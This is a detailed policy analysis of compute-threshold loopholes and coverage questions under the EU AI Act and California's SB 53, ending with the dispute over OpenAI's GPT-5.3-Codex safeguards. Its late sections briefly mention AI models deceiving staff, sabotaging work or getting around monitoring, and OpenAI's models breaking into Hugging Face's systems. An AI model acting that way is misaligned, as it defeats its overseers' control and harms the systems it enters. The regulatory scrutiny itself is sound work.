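Some of these categories are hard to separate. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10. But it does not have to count a failed experiment in generating data. A developer that trained on a quarter of its synthetic data could call the rest a failed experiment, and only records from the time would show whether it had treated the rest as a separate experiment.

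Whole training runs raise the same difficulty. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model at 3 × 10^24 FLOP each and releases the best one. It could report 3 × 10^24 FLOP, arguing that the other four runs only gave its staff information. The Commission could apply the reasoning about the 100 samples and require the developer to report the total for all five, 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. It is unclear from the annex which figure is right.

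The exclusion covers training reward models, but a developer also uses compute to run them throughout reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries tasks and learns from the scores. That compute probably counts under the general rule, since it contributes to the model's capabilities.

Providers should make their first estimate before the large pre-training run starts. If it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it doesn't, they should keep tracking their compute for as long as they develop the model, including after release, because any later training they do on it adds to the total.

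The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The provider should also document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty of the estimate.

### A model just under the threshold

Training a hypothetical model with 60 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (6 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The developer also uses a 200-billion-parameter teacher to generate 4 trillion tokens of private synthetic data. Generating text takes only forward passes, so the usual approximation is 2 · P · D, where P is now the size of the teacher. This adds 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24. Reinforcement learning adds another 1.0 × 10^24. The total is 9.8 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold.

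| How the count changes | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| As above, under the EU method | 9.8 × 10^24 | No |
| The true figure is 30 percent higher than the estimate | 1.27 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The developer makes the synthetic data public | 8.2 × 10^24 | No |
| The developer generated 8 trillion tokens and threw half away | 1.14 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The count includes training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens | 2.78 × 10^25 | Yes |

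The 30 percent error margin matters for any reported total above about 7.7 × 10^24, because the true total could then exceed the 10^25 threshold. If the error in this case is equally likely to fall anywhere within the margin, the chance that the true total exceeds the threshold is 47 percent. The Commission expects providers to notify it once they can foresee that a model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold. A provider in this position should either notify the Commission or produce a better estimate, which is much easier to do after the training run than before it.

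The wording of the margin also leaves room for creative compliance. A provider that believed its total was 1.2 × 10^25 could report 9.8 × 10^24, since the higher figure is within 30 percent of the lower one. This reading is unlikely to succeed, since the Commission says the margin exists because precise estimates are hard to obtain, and the AI Act's threshold applies to the compute itself. A regulator can avoid the argument by asking for the provider's central estimate along with the range.

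Publishing the synthetic data removes 1.6 × 10^24 from the count without changing the model. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it apart from other text on the internet. That reason is weak when the developer generated the data itself and has the records. Publishing has a drawback for the developer, because competitors can use the data, and some public benefit, because researchers can inspect it. However, the annex sets no deadline for publishing, so a developer could wait to see its total before deciding whether to publish.

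Training the teacher took 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the student's own total. The Commission does not explain in the annex why it leaves teachers out, but including them would produce some odd results. Training a student with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes only 6 × 10^21 FLOP. If this teacher's compute were added, the law would presume the student to be among the most capable models in the world. The exclusion therefore makes sense for small students but is much harder to defend for a student just under the threshold.

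California's SB 53 has a much shorter rule, which counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. It includes both integer and floating-point operations. The law contains no formula or error margin, and no mention of synthetic data or teacher models.

Suppose a developer spends 8.5 × 10^25 operations on the original training run, 1.0 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 1.6 × 10^25 on generating private data. California's statute names only the first two stages, which total 9.5 × 10^25 and fall under its 10^26 threshold. Adding the data generation brings the total to 1.11 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The developer could argue that the legislature listed what it wanted counted. The state could reply that the statute's word "include" usually introduces examples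 rather than a complete list. Both readings are reasonable, so California's Department of Technology should raise the point when it recommends changes to the definitions.

### Raising capability without raising the count

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can make a model more capable without increasing its counted compute. It covers the law at the end of 2024, when President Biden's executive order was still in force. The Commission's guidelines and SB 53 have since closed some of the gaps it identified.

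The simplest gap was that the executive order did not make clear whether **fine-tuning** counted toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer could have trained a model to just below the threshold and called any further training fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, either in a single round or across several rounds combined.

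They derived that figure from a scaling law in which a model's error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. They took a 2 percent fall in error as the smallest improvement that would reliably stand out from random variation, which requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much compute, or 14.4 percent more. They wanted to spare ordinary fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. They noted that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

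A 15 percent allowance would give developers another limit to stay just under, though. A developer could train a model to 9 × 10^25, add 14 percent in fine-tuning and reach about 1.03 × 10^26, but only the original training would count towards the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite research in which fine-tuning with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute greatly improved performance on some tasks. The EU and California now count all the fine-tuning a developer does on its own model, which seems better. The 80,000 modified versions are mostly other people's work, and the EU has a separate rule for those. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if they use more than a third of its original compute.

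**Model reuse** includes distillation and two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", a new model learns from a trained one but can surpass it. In "reincarnation", developers use earlier trained models to train a new one quickly. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. They propose that regulators either cover every model that learned from one above the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for any model made through reuse.

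The tenfold figure is an upper estimate, and the evidence for it is mixed. Some of it measures how much smaller a student model was than its teacher, which doesn't show that the student was as good. In one direct comparison presented by Pistillo and Villalobos, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. A tenfold lower threshold would therefore apply to many models that are no more capable than ones the law doesn't cover. It would also require a definition of distillation, since a lot of training text now comes from other models.

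A rule that covers students of large teachers is more precise, but it would still cover the tiny student described above unless students also had to meet a lower threshold of their own. It would also address what Pistillo and Villalobos call an "incognito" model, a teacher above the threshold that the developer never releases. They point out that whether this trick works depends on how thoroughly regulators verify compute and whether they check unreleased models.

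**Model expansion** means putting a small model's trained parameters inside a larger model and then training the larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces training compute by 20 to 76 percent, depending on the method, and suggest lowering the threshold for expanded models to a half, or to a fifth to be cautious. Under the EU guidelines, the developer has to add the small model's compute to that of the larger one, so it can't hide the first stage. Expansion still reduces the total compute needed, but so do other efficiency gains, and if each had its own lower threshold, developers would have to argue over how to classify every new training method.

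**Extra inference compute** is the hardest of the four to fit into a training threshold. Inference is running a trained model to answer a request. A developer can get better answers from the same model by having it work longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, where answers are easier to check, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the normal inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase.

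One proposal is to convert the extra inference compute into its training equivalent. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations would normally use about 10^11 operations per request. If the developer raised that to 10^14, the regulator would treat the model as if it had taken 10^26 operations to train. The exchange rate varies by task, and the extra cost of every request may discourage developers from increasing inference this way.

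That proposal also has the problem that customers can often choose how long a model works on a request. The same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and its developer could not know before training whether the law applied. A regulator would do better to ask how much a model improves with more inference and consider the answer when deciding whether to examine the model more closely. The European Commission can act on the answer through its power to designate models, which California lacks, so this gap is larger in California.

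### The industry's method and the case against it

In May 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI companies, published a brief called *Measuring Training Compute*. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) criticise most of its main recommendations in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. By their account, the Forum wanted to let the calculation method depend on the context, count only end-to-end training, and leave out repeated calculations and discarded branches of development. They agree with the Forum that practical approximations should be allowed.

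There is a reasonable case for each of these positions. Engineers can estimate the compute for a single training run from a few known quantities before it starts. Repeating calculations to save memory doesn't improve the model, so counting the repeats would give two identical models different totals if one developer had less memory. Developers also try many things that never lead to a product, and to count these they would have to decide which research belongs to which model. The Commission also left out repeated calculations and research that only teaches staff. This suggests that those two exclusions are more than a loophole, although the support is not fully independent because companies could take part in the Commission's public consultation.

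Casper and colleagues argue that a developer should count all the compute it uses on a project, because developers can move work into any category the rules exempt. They go further than the Commission in three ways. They would count operations that the hardware performs even though they are not needed in theory, such as multiplying by zero. They would also count the training of teacher models, and they would count discarded branches because choosing the best of several models is part of making a good one.

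The main example Casper and colleagues give of a misleadingly low count is DeepSeek's V3 model. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million, but this figure left out the cost of developing R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 had partly learned. DeepSeek did state that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, and no legal duty depended on it. The example is therefore good evidence that a narrow count can be far below the cost of a project, but not that DeepSeek was gaming a rule.

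Casper and colleagues make two exceptions to counting all compute. The first is for freely available data and models, because their origins are often impossible to trace and everyone already has the capabilities they provide. A developer could exploit this by releasing a half-finished model, then building on it, so they suggest counting anything the same developer released within about six months before the project began. This would be a useful addition to the EU rules, which have no such time limit for synthetic data that a developer publishes itself.

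The second exception is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. They fear that counting this work would discourage developers from doing it. But they admit that developers may present ordinary improvements as safety work, and they would require a written justification that an auditor could check. The Commission leaves out safety testing but counts any training that changes the parameters, whatever its purpose. The Commission's rule seems better here. If fine-tuning for safety takes less than 1 percent of the total, as Pistillo and Villalobos's figure for fine-tuning in general suggests, counting it will rarely push a model over the threshold. Exempting it would give developers a reason to argue about the purpose of every stage of training.

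Two more of their principles concern the threshold itself. They want separate triggers for cost and compute, either of which would be enough, because developers can trade one for the other. For example, a developer can replace expensive human-written data, which takes no compute, with model-written data, which costs less but takes a lot of compute. They also want regulators to update thresholds and counting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months. This would keep up with the technology, but the rules could change halfway through a long training run. A regulator could avoid this by applying each update only to runs that start after it.

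Both groups have a stake in the rules. The Forum represents companies that would have to comply, while one of the three critics works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, and the institute's fellowships fund the other two. They disagree mostly about what to include in a single total, and much of that disagreement would matter less if regulators could see the separate parts of that total. The remaining principle in Casper and colleagues' list, an itemised report that an auditor can check, is therefore probably the most useful.

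### What an itemised report should contain

When a provider notifies the Commission, it has to give its total to two significant figures and describe how it estimated it. A regulator can't tell from "9.8 × 10^24" what the developer left out, and a developer below the threshold doesn't have to send even that. A better report would contain:

- the estimate the developer made before the run, the final figure with its range, and an explanation of any difference
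- for each training stage, the parameters used per token, the tokens processed including repeats, and the chip-hours, peak speed, precision and utilisation, so that a reader can apply both formulas
- for synthetic data, the model that generated it, the tokens generated and kept, and the date of any publication
- for reinforcement learning, the compute spent on generating attempts and scoring them as well as on updating the model
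- any weights the developer merged or started from, with the compute behind them
- any teacher models, with their own training compute listed separately rather than added to the total
- every other exclusion, including discarded runs, with its approximate size, the reason for it and the date of the decision
- how much the model's test results improve with extra inference compute

Developers should already have most of this information, because they can't run a large training cluster without such records. The reports would contain trade secrets, so developers should be able to submit them to the regulator in confidence, but should still have to submit them. To limit the burden, a law could require the report only from developers whose estimate is at least 70 percent of the threshold.

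The Commission can already obtain some of this information. According to its *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers computational resources and give it to the AI Office on request. Providers of some open-source models are exempt. If a provider considers its model ordinary, the figure in those documents may cover only the compute that updates the parameters. An official checking the model against the 10^25 threshold should therefore ask specifically for the cumulative total.

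The clearest sign that a developer has skewed its count to stay under the threshold is that every doubtful choice lowers the total. A developer acting in good faith will usually make some choices that raise it. An exclusion is also suspicious if the developer decided on it only after learning the total, for instance by relabelling a training stage as research or publishing a dataset in the week the model would have crossed the threshold. A change of counting method between models is also worth questioning, especially if the old method would have put the new model over the threshold.

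The two formulas can also be checked against each other. By the architecture formula, pre-training the invented model took 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the developer's records show 4,000 H100s running for 70 days at 40 percent of a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. The hardware formula then gives about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The extra 2.4 × 10^24 could come from repeating every forward pass to save memory, which would add 2 · P · D, the same amount. The EU rules allow the developer to leave that out. The extra could also come from a training stage missing from the report. The training logs should show which, and a developer that used the lower figure ought to have the explanation ready.

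## Deciding which model, developer and release is covered

A developer that has counted its compute honestly can still argue, sometimes correctly, that the total covers two separate models, that another company trained the model, or that nobody has released it yet. The laws also define "model", "developer" and "release" differently, so the same facts can create duties in the EU but not in California.

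### When a changed model becomes a new one

The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run. Anything the provider does to it after that, or pays someone else to do, counts as further development of that model, whether it happens before or after release. The provider has to keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date throughout, and can't restart the compute count by giving the model a new version number.

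It is harder to decide whether a distilled model is new. The Commission cites distillation, merging and quantisation (storing the parameters less precisely) as reasons why it is difficult to say where one model ends and another begins. A quantised copy of a covered model should count as the same model. A small student model trained from scratch on the outputs of a covered model (its teacher) has had its own pre-training run, so its developer can call it new, and the EU's counting rules then leave out the teacher. Calling it new is much less convincing if the developer started the student from some of the teacher's layers. A regulator should therefore ask where the student's first weights came from.

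In California, a developer gains by arguing that an updated model has changed little, because SB 53 requires a new transparency report only if the model is "substantially modified". The official text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), gives no guidance on that phrase beyond requiring a large developer's safety framework to describe how the developer decides what qualifies. A smaller frontier developer doesn't need a written test.

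*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how a developer could keep changing a model indefinitely without meeting its own test for a material change. The developer assesses the model in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools every day. By March the model may be much more capable, even though the developer considered each change immaterial.

Suppose a developer's criterion for reporting an update is a rise of more than five points on a test of dangerous abilities, and it releases ten updates that each add two points. If it compares each update with the one before, it never has to report, even though the score rises by 20 points in total. If it compares each update with the last version it reported on, it has to report the third, sixth and ninth updates. A law could require developers to use the last reported version as the baseline.

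The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the AI Act, has a milder form of the same problem. Providers must update their reports to the Commission when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has "materially undermined" their earlier safety case, and they make that judgement themselves. But the Code lists changes that can trigger an update, such as access to more tools or an increase in inference compute, and an official can check whether those changes happened.

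### Building on another company's model

The Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission.

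If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of that is 2 × 10^25. A modifier that spends 1.9 × 10^25 is under the one-third limit and has no provider duties. A company that trains a model from scratch with 1.1 × 10^25 is over the 10^25 threshold and has all of them. The modifier used about 70 percent more compute than the other company and started from a much stronger base.

The Commission chose a relative limit because the compute needed for a given modification generally grows with the size of the model, so a fixed limit would be stricter on people who work with large models. A relative limit is fair for ordinary fine-tuning, but when the original model used more than 3 × 10^25, a third of its compute is above the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission could fix this by setting the limit at a third of the original's compute or 10^25, whichever is lower. This would affect very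 few modifiers, since the Commission says that few modifications may currently reach even a third.

To apply the rule, the modifier also has to know how much compute was used to train the original model. If it can't be expected to know that figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk drops to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A modifier of a very large model therefore benefits from having an estimate, especially a high one. If outsiders estimate the original's training compute at between 2 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25, the limit could be anything from 6.7 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. A modifier that has used 10^25 can choose an estimate high enough to exempt it. The Commission should have the original provider's own figure from its notification and can check the estimate against it.

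Two details of the one-third rule make it easier for modifiers to stay under the limit. The rule uses the narrower of the Commission's two meanings of training compute, so a modifier can leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. The guidelines also refer to "the modification" without specifying whether to add up the compute from several rounds. Three rounds of 10^25 on the model above would total half of its original compute, although each round is well under the limit. Adding them up is the more sensible reading, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by pausing between rounds.

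The European Commission could still treat a smaller modification as significant, because the one-third figure is only "indicative". This discretion matters, since Pistillo and Villalobos reported that even light fine-tuning can greatly improve performance on some tests. But the Commission's FAQ states that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third, and a company in a dispute would quote it.

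It may also be unclear who modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online interface, the developer keeps the weights. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding which of them modified the model.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third rule. It defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person" has used or intends to use. Suppose one company uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model and publishes the weights, and a second company uses another 5 × 10^25 to improve it, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. In the EU, both companies would be providers, because the second used more than a third of the original compute. In California, neither company has used more than 10^26 operations, so neither seems to be a frontier developer, although a single company that did all the same work would be one.

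### Which company is the developer

California's result is defensible if the two companies in that example are unrelated, but it is a loophole if they belong to the same group. SB 53 defines an affiliate as anyone who controls a company, is under its control or shares a controller with it, including through intermediaries. The revenue test adds up the revenue of all affiliates, but the compute test doesn't mention them. A group could therefore use the loophole by having one subsidiary do the pre-training and another do the reinforcement learning.

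The state could reply that the parent company directed both stages and therefore trained the model itself. That argument would be strong if the same engineers used the same data centre for both stages, and weaker if the subsidiaries really operated separately. The legislature could settle the matter by adding "together with its affiliates" to the compute test.

SB 53 doesn't define control, which makes it unclear how the law applies to joint projects. If two large companies each own half of a laboratory, both can claim that they don't control it. The laboratory would then be a large frontier developer only if its own revenue exceeded $500 million. A fixed ownership threshold would be clearer, but investors could keep their stakes below it. A law could combine the threshold with other signs of control, such as the right to appoint directors or to veto a release.

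Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. This includes a company that hires a contractor to build a model and then markets it, but not a website that only hosts the model. If a consortium commissions a model, the provider is usually its coordinator, but may be the consortium itself. If the provider is a small foundation, it could have duties that only its much larger members have the staff and records to carry out, so the members should agree in writing who will supply what.

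California's wording covers anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A contractor that runs the training clearly fits the first part, and the customer that ordered it arguably fits the second. Each may assume the other is reporting.

A developer outside the EU can also avoid being the provider by clearly ruling out any use of its model on the EU market. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company becomes the provider. This protects developers that don't want European business, but a developer could also abuse it by putting the exclusion in its licence and then ignoring the European companies building on its model. Those companies would become the providers without having the developer's training records. An official should ask what the developer does to enforce the exclusion, and whether it earns money from those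 companies.

New York requires large developers to identify themselves in a disclosure statement. Kwon and Casper point out that California has no such register and has to work out for itself which companies its law covers.

### Previews, experiments and chosen partners

The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market, which means first supplying it in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. SB 53's transparency report is due when a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Neither law has a category for previews or experimental releases.

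| Who gets access | On the market in the EU? | Deployed in California? |
|---|---|---|
| The public, free of charge, under an "experimental" label | Yes, if the activity is commercial | Yes, unless development or evaluation is the primary purpose |
| Ten chosen partners who pay for a preview | Yes, if any of them gets it in the EU | Yes, unless development or evaluation is the primary purpose |
| Outside testers who only look for dangerous behaviour | Probably not | No |
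| Anyone who downloads the weights | Yes, if the activity is commercial | Yes |
| Staff, for work that is essential to a customer product | Yes, according to the Commission | No |
| Staff, for research on the next model | Disputed | No |

SB 53 doesn't define "third party" either. A developer that shares a model with its parent company or a joint-venture partner might argue that it has not deployed the model.

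Companies used such arguments in two disputes in 2025. No law required a safety report at the time, but the two companies involved had voluntarily promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and opened it to users of its free app within days. It published a model card, a short document on the model's abilities, limits and safety testing, about three weeks later. Before then, Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had already tested the model for safety, that experimental releases were a limited way to get feedback, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

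OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card, OpenAI's version of the same document. The company told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get a separate card.

Neither company has published its model's training compute, so we can't tell whether either model would have been above California's threshold. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was, Google's report under SB 53 would have been due on the day of release unless Google could show that the release was primarily for development or evaluation. Most releases produce useful feedback, so that would be hard to show for an app open to the general public.

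If GPT-4.1 was above California's compute threshold, OpenAI's explanation wouldn't exempt the model, because SB 53 defines a frontier model by compute, not by whether better models exist. If it was above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, OpenAI could include the explanation in its notice to the Commission, but that would not suspend its duties.

Both companies had a point. A card written after a few weeks of limited use can be more informative, and a full report on every minor model would take staff time that a more dangerous model may need. A law could allow for this by requiring a short report at release and a fuller one a month later, but it should not let the developer postpone the first report by choosing a label.

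### Models that stay inside the company

Companies often use a model themselves before they release it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. He also cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that the best internal models are on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. If internal use doesn't count, the most capable models may be outside some of the rules for that long, and a company could keep a model there permanently.

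In California, internal use never counts as deployment because no third party gets the model. A frontier developer must still report critical safety incidents, even if it never releases anything. Large developers must also review their risk assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper observe that the word could refer to the length or volume of use, or to how far staff rely on the results.

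They also describe a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in which a narrow definition can undo a broad duty. The bill would require every developer of advanced AI to take part in a government testing programme, but its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only to models that leave the developer's custody. In their reading, a company could run a powerful model internally for years in violation of the law, and the government might never find out.

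Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal use. The argument against coverage is that the Act applies to an AI *system* when someone places it on the market or "puts it into service", but to a general-purpose *model* only when someone places it on the market. The Act's definition of general-purpose models also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

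The best argument that the Act covers models used only inside a company has three steps. To be of much use there, a model needs access to tools, code and computing power, which makes it part of an AI system. Supplying a system for one's own use counts as putting it into service. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds this more persuasive than stretching "placing on the market" to cover a provider's use of a model in its own business, which would remove most of the difference between that term and "putting into service". He adds that if the Act left out internal general-purpose models, it would cover weaker internal systems but not the most capable ones.

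However, the same recital says the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. Following this passage, the Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to such a product or service, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

Much therefore depends on what "essential" means. Google has used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, to make its data centres more efficient. Google could say its services would run without AlphaEvolve, but at a higher cost. A regulator could say customers now depend on systems AlphaEvolve helped to design. A reasonable test would be to ask what would happen to customers if the company stopped using the model.

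A company could also rely on the Act's exemption for models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think a model used to speed up commercial AI development should not qualify, because that research is aimed at a product. That seems right, and the word "sole" makes it difficult to claim the exemption for a model that also writes code for existing products.

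In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that such a model is exempt from the AI Act. The incident alone doesn't settle whether the Act applies. A regulator would need to know how much compute went into the model, whether anyone used it or its output in the EU, and whether OpenAI was still only testing it or already relied on it for other work.

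### Questions for a firm that says it is outside the rule

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. A firm that has done these checks should be able to answer questions about them from its existing records.

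1. Which pre-training run did the model's weights come from, and what has anyone done to them since?
2. Which version did you last report on, and how do the current version's test results compare with that one's?
3. If you modified another company's model, where did you get your figure for its training compute, and which lower estimates did you reject? How much have you spent on all your modifications together?
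4. Which companies carried out, paid for and directed each stage of training? Who owns them, and who holds the weights?
5. Who outside the company has had access, since when and on what terms? If you call this an evaluation, what was the test plan, when does it end, and what have you done with the results?
6. Which staff and automated processes use the model, and are any of them in the EU? What would happen to your customers if you switched it off tomorrow?
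7. How have you described the model to investors, customers and other regulators? A firm that tells investors its internal model writes most of its code will struggle to tell a regulator that the model is only a prototype.
8. What change would bring the model within the law, and who in the company is responsible for noticing it?

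## Holding a firm to a safety framework it wrote itself

California's law mainly requires the large developers it covers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state lists the subjects the framework must address, but the developer decides almost everything it promises about them. A court would then hold the developer to its own wording. In 2026 a watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not following its framework.

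### What SB 53 requires and what it leaves open

SB 53, in AGORA's copy, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages risk from internal use. The law sets no minimum for any of them, so a developer that wrote "we consult outside evaluators when we think it useful" would have described its approach to outside evaluation.

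The law makes these descriptions enforceable. The state can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. A developer has a defence for a statement that it made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. But nothing in the text excuses a failure to follow the framework, even if the developer honestly misread it.

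Before or at release, a large developer must publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with their results. A framework that calls for few assessments therefore also limits what the public learns.

Developers must review their frameworks every year and may change them at any time. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, which nobody has to approve. Suppose a developer finds on 1 March that its new model is capable enough for its framework to require stronger safeguards. It amends the framework on 2 March to remove that requirement, releases the model on 3 March and publishes the amendment on 1 April, within the 30 days. The state could argue that a developer must comply with the framework it has published, so the old version still applied on 3 March. That seems the better reading, because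 otherwise nobody outside the company could know which rules were in force. The legislature could remove the doubt by making amendments take effect only on publication.

One argument for letting developers write the rules is that the methods change quickly. OpenAI revised its cybersecurity tests several times between April 2025 and February 2026, so a statute that named a particular test would soon have been out of date. Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, has said that the law's lack of prescription is arguably a strength for this reason. A company will also find it hard to argue that a rule it wrote is unworkable.

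The drawback of holding developers to their own safety protocols is that promising more exposes them to more legal risk. A developer that promises an outside test before every release breaks the law if it skips one, while a developer that promises only to consider outside tests complies even if it never runs any. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The final law doesn't require these audits, and they wouldn't have strengthened a weak protocol.

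### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it was the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), however, the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. The model had met the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. In one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on a computer network, while its predecessor completed 8.

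OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines the company's danger levels, sets requirements for models rated High. For cybersecurity, these include safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their work.

Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and might therefore have violated SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". It said that the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range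 autonomy, and that it believed the model lacked such autonomy. The allegation depends on the Preparedness Framework being the one OpenAI had to follow under SB 53 at the time, and OpenAI did not contest this in its reported reply.

The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the entry for High cyber capability, in a column that describes the risks, where OpenAI warned that a model with both abilities might get around its monitoring. This is the only risk in the entry that comes from the model itself rather than from a malicious user, so a reader could reasonably link the misalignment safeguards to it.

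But the safeguards are in a separate column, which doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI added a condition in that column when it wanted one, limiting the safeguards against misuse to external deployment. Elsewhere, the framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" as a claim OpenAI can make in a safeguards report to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. That suggests OpenAI was supposed to argue the point in such a report, not use it as a reason to skip one. Another table's row on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any tracked category. OpenAI could answer that the row applies only to models with that autonomy, and that the column is headed "Potential response". On the wording as a whole, the Midas Project has the better argument, though OpenAI's reading isn't frivolous.

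Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions that is enough to cause one of the severe harms at the High level. Finishing a long coding task does not meet that definition. In the system card, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability and had used substitutes. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company's experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

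The other evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a test by Irregular, an outside security firm.

OpenAI applied the High cyber rating because it couldn't rule out the capability. But since it had no evidence of the autonomy, it did not apply the misalignment safeguards. If it had been equally cautious about both, the duty would have applied even on its own reading. OpenAI was already monitoring internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

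OpenAI deserves some credit for explaining its reading in the system card on the day of release, before the Midas Project made its allegation. But SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework easily, and OpenAI could have done so before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, criticised OpenAI for releasing the model without either following the framework or updating it. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. An investigator would want to know whether OpenAI noticed the ambiguity before or after it decided to treat the model as High.

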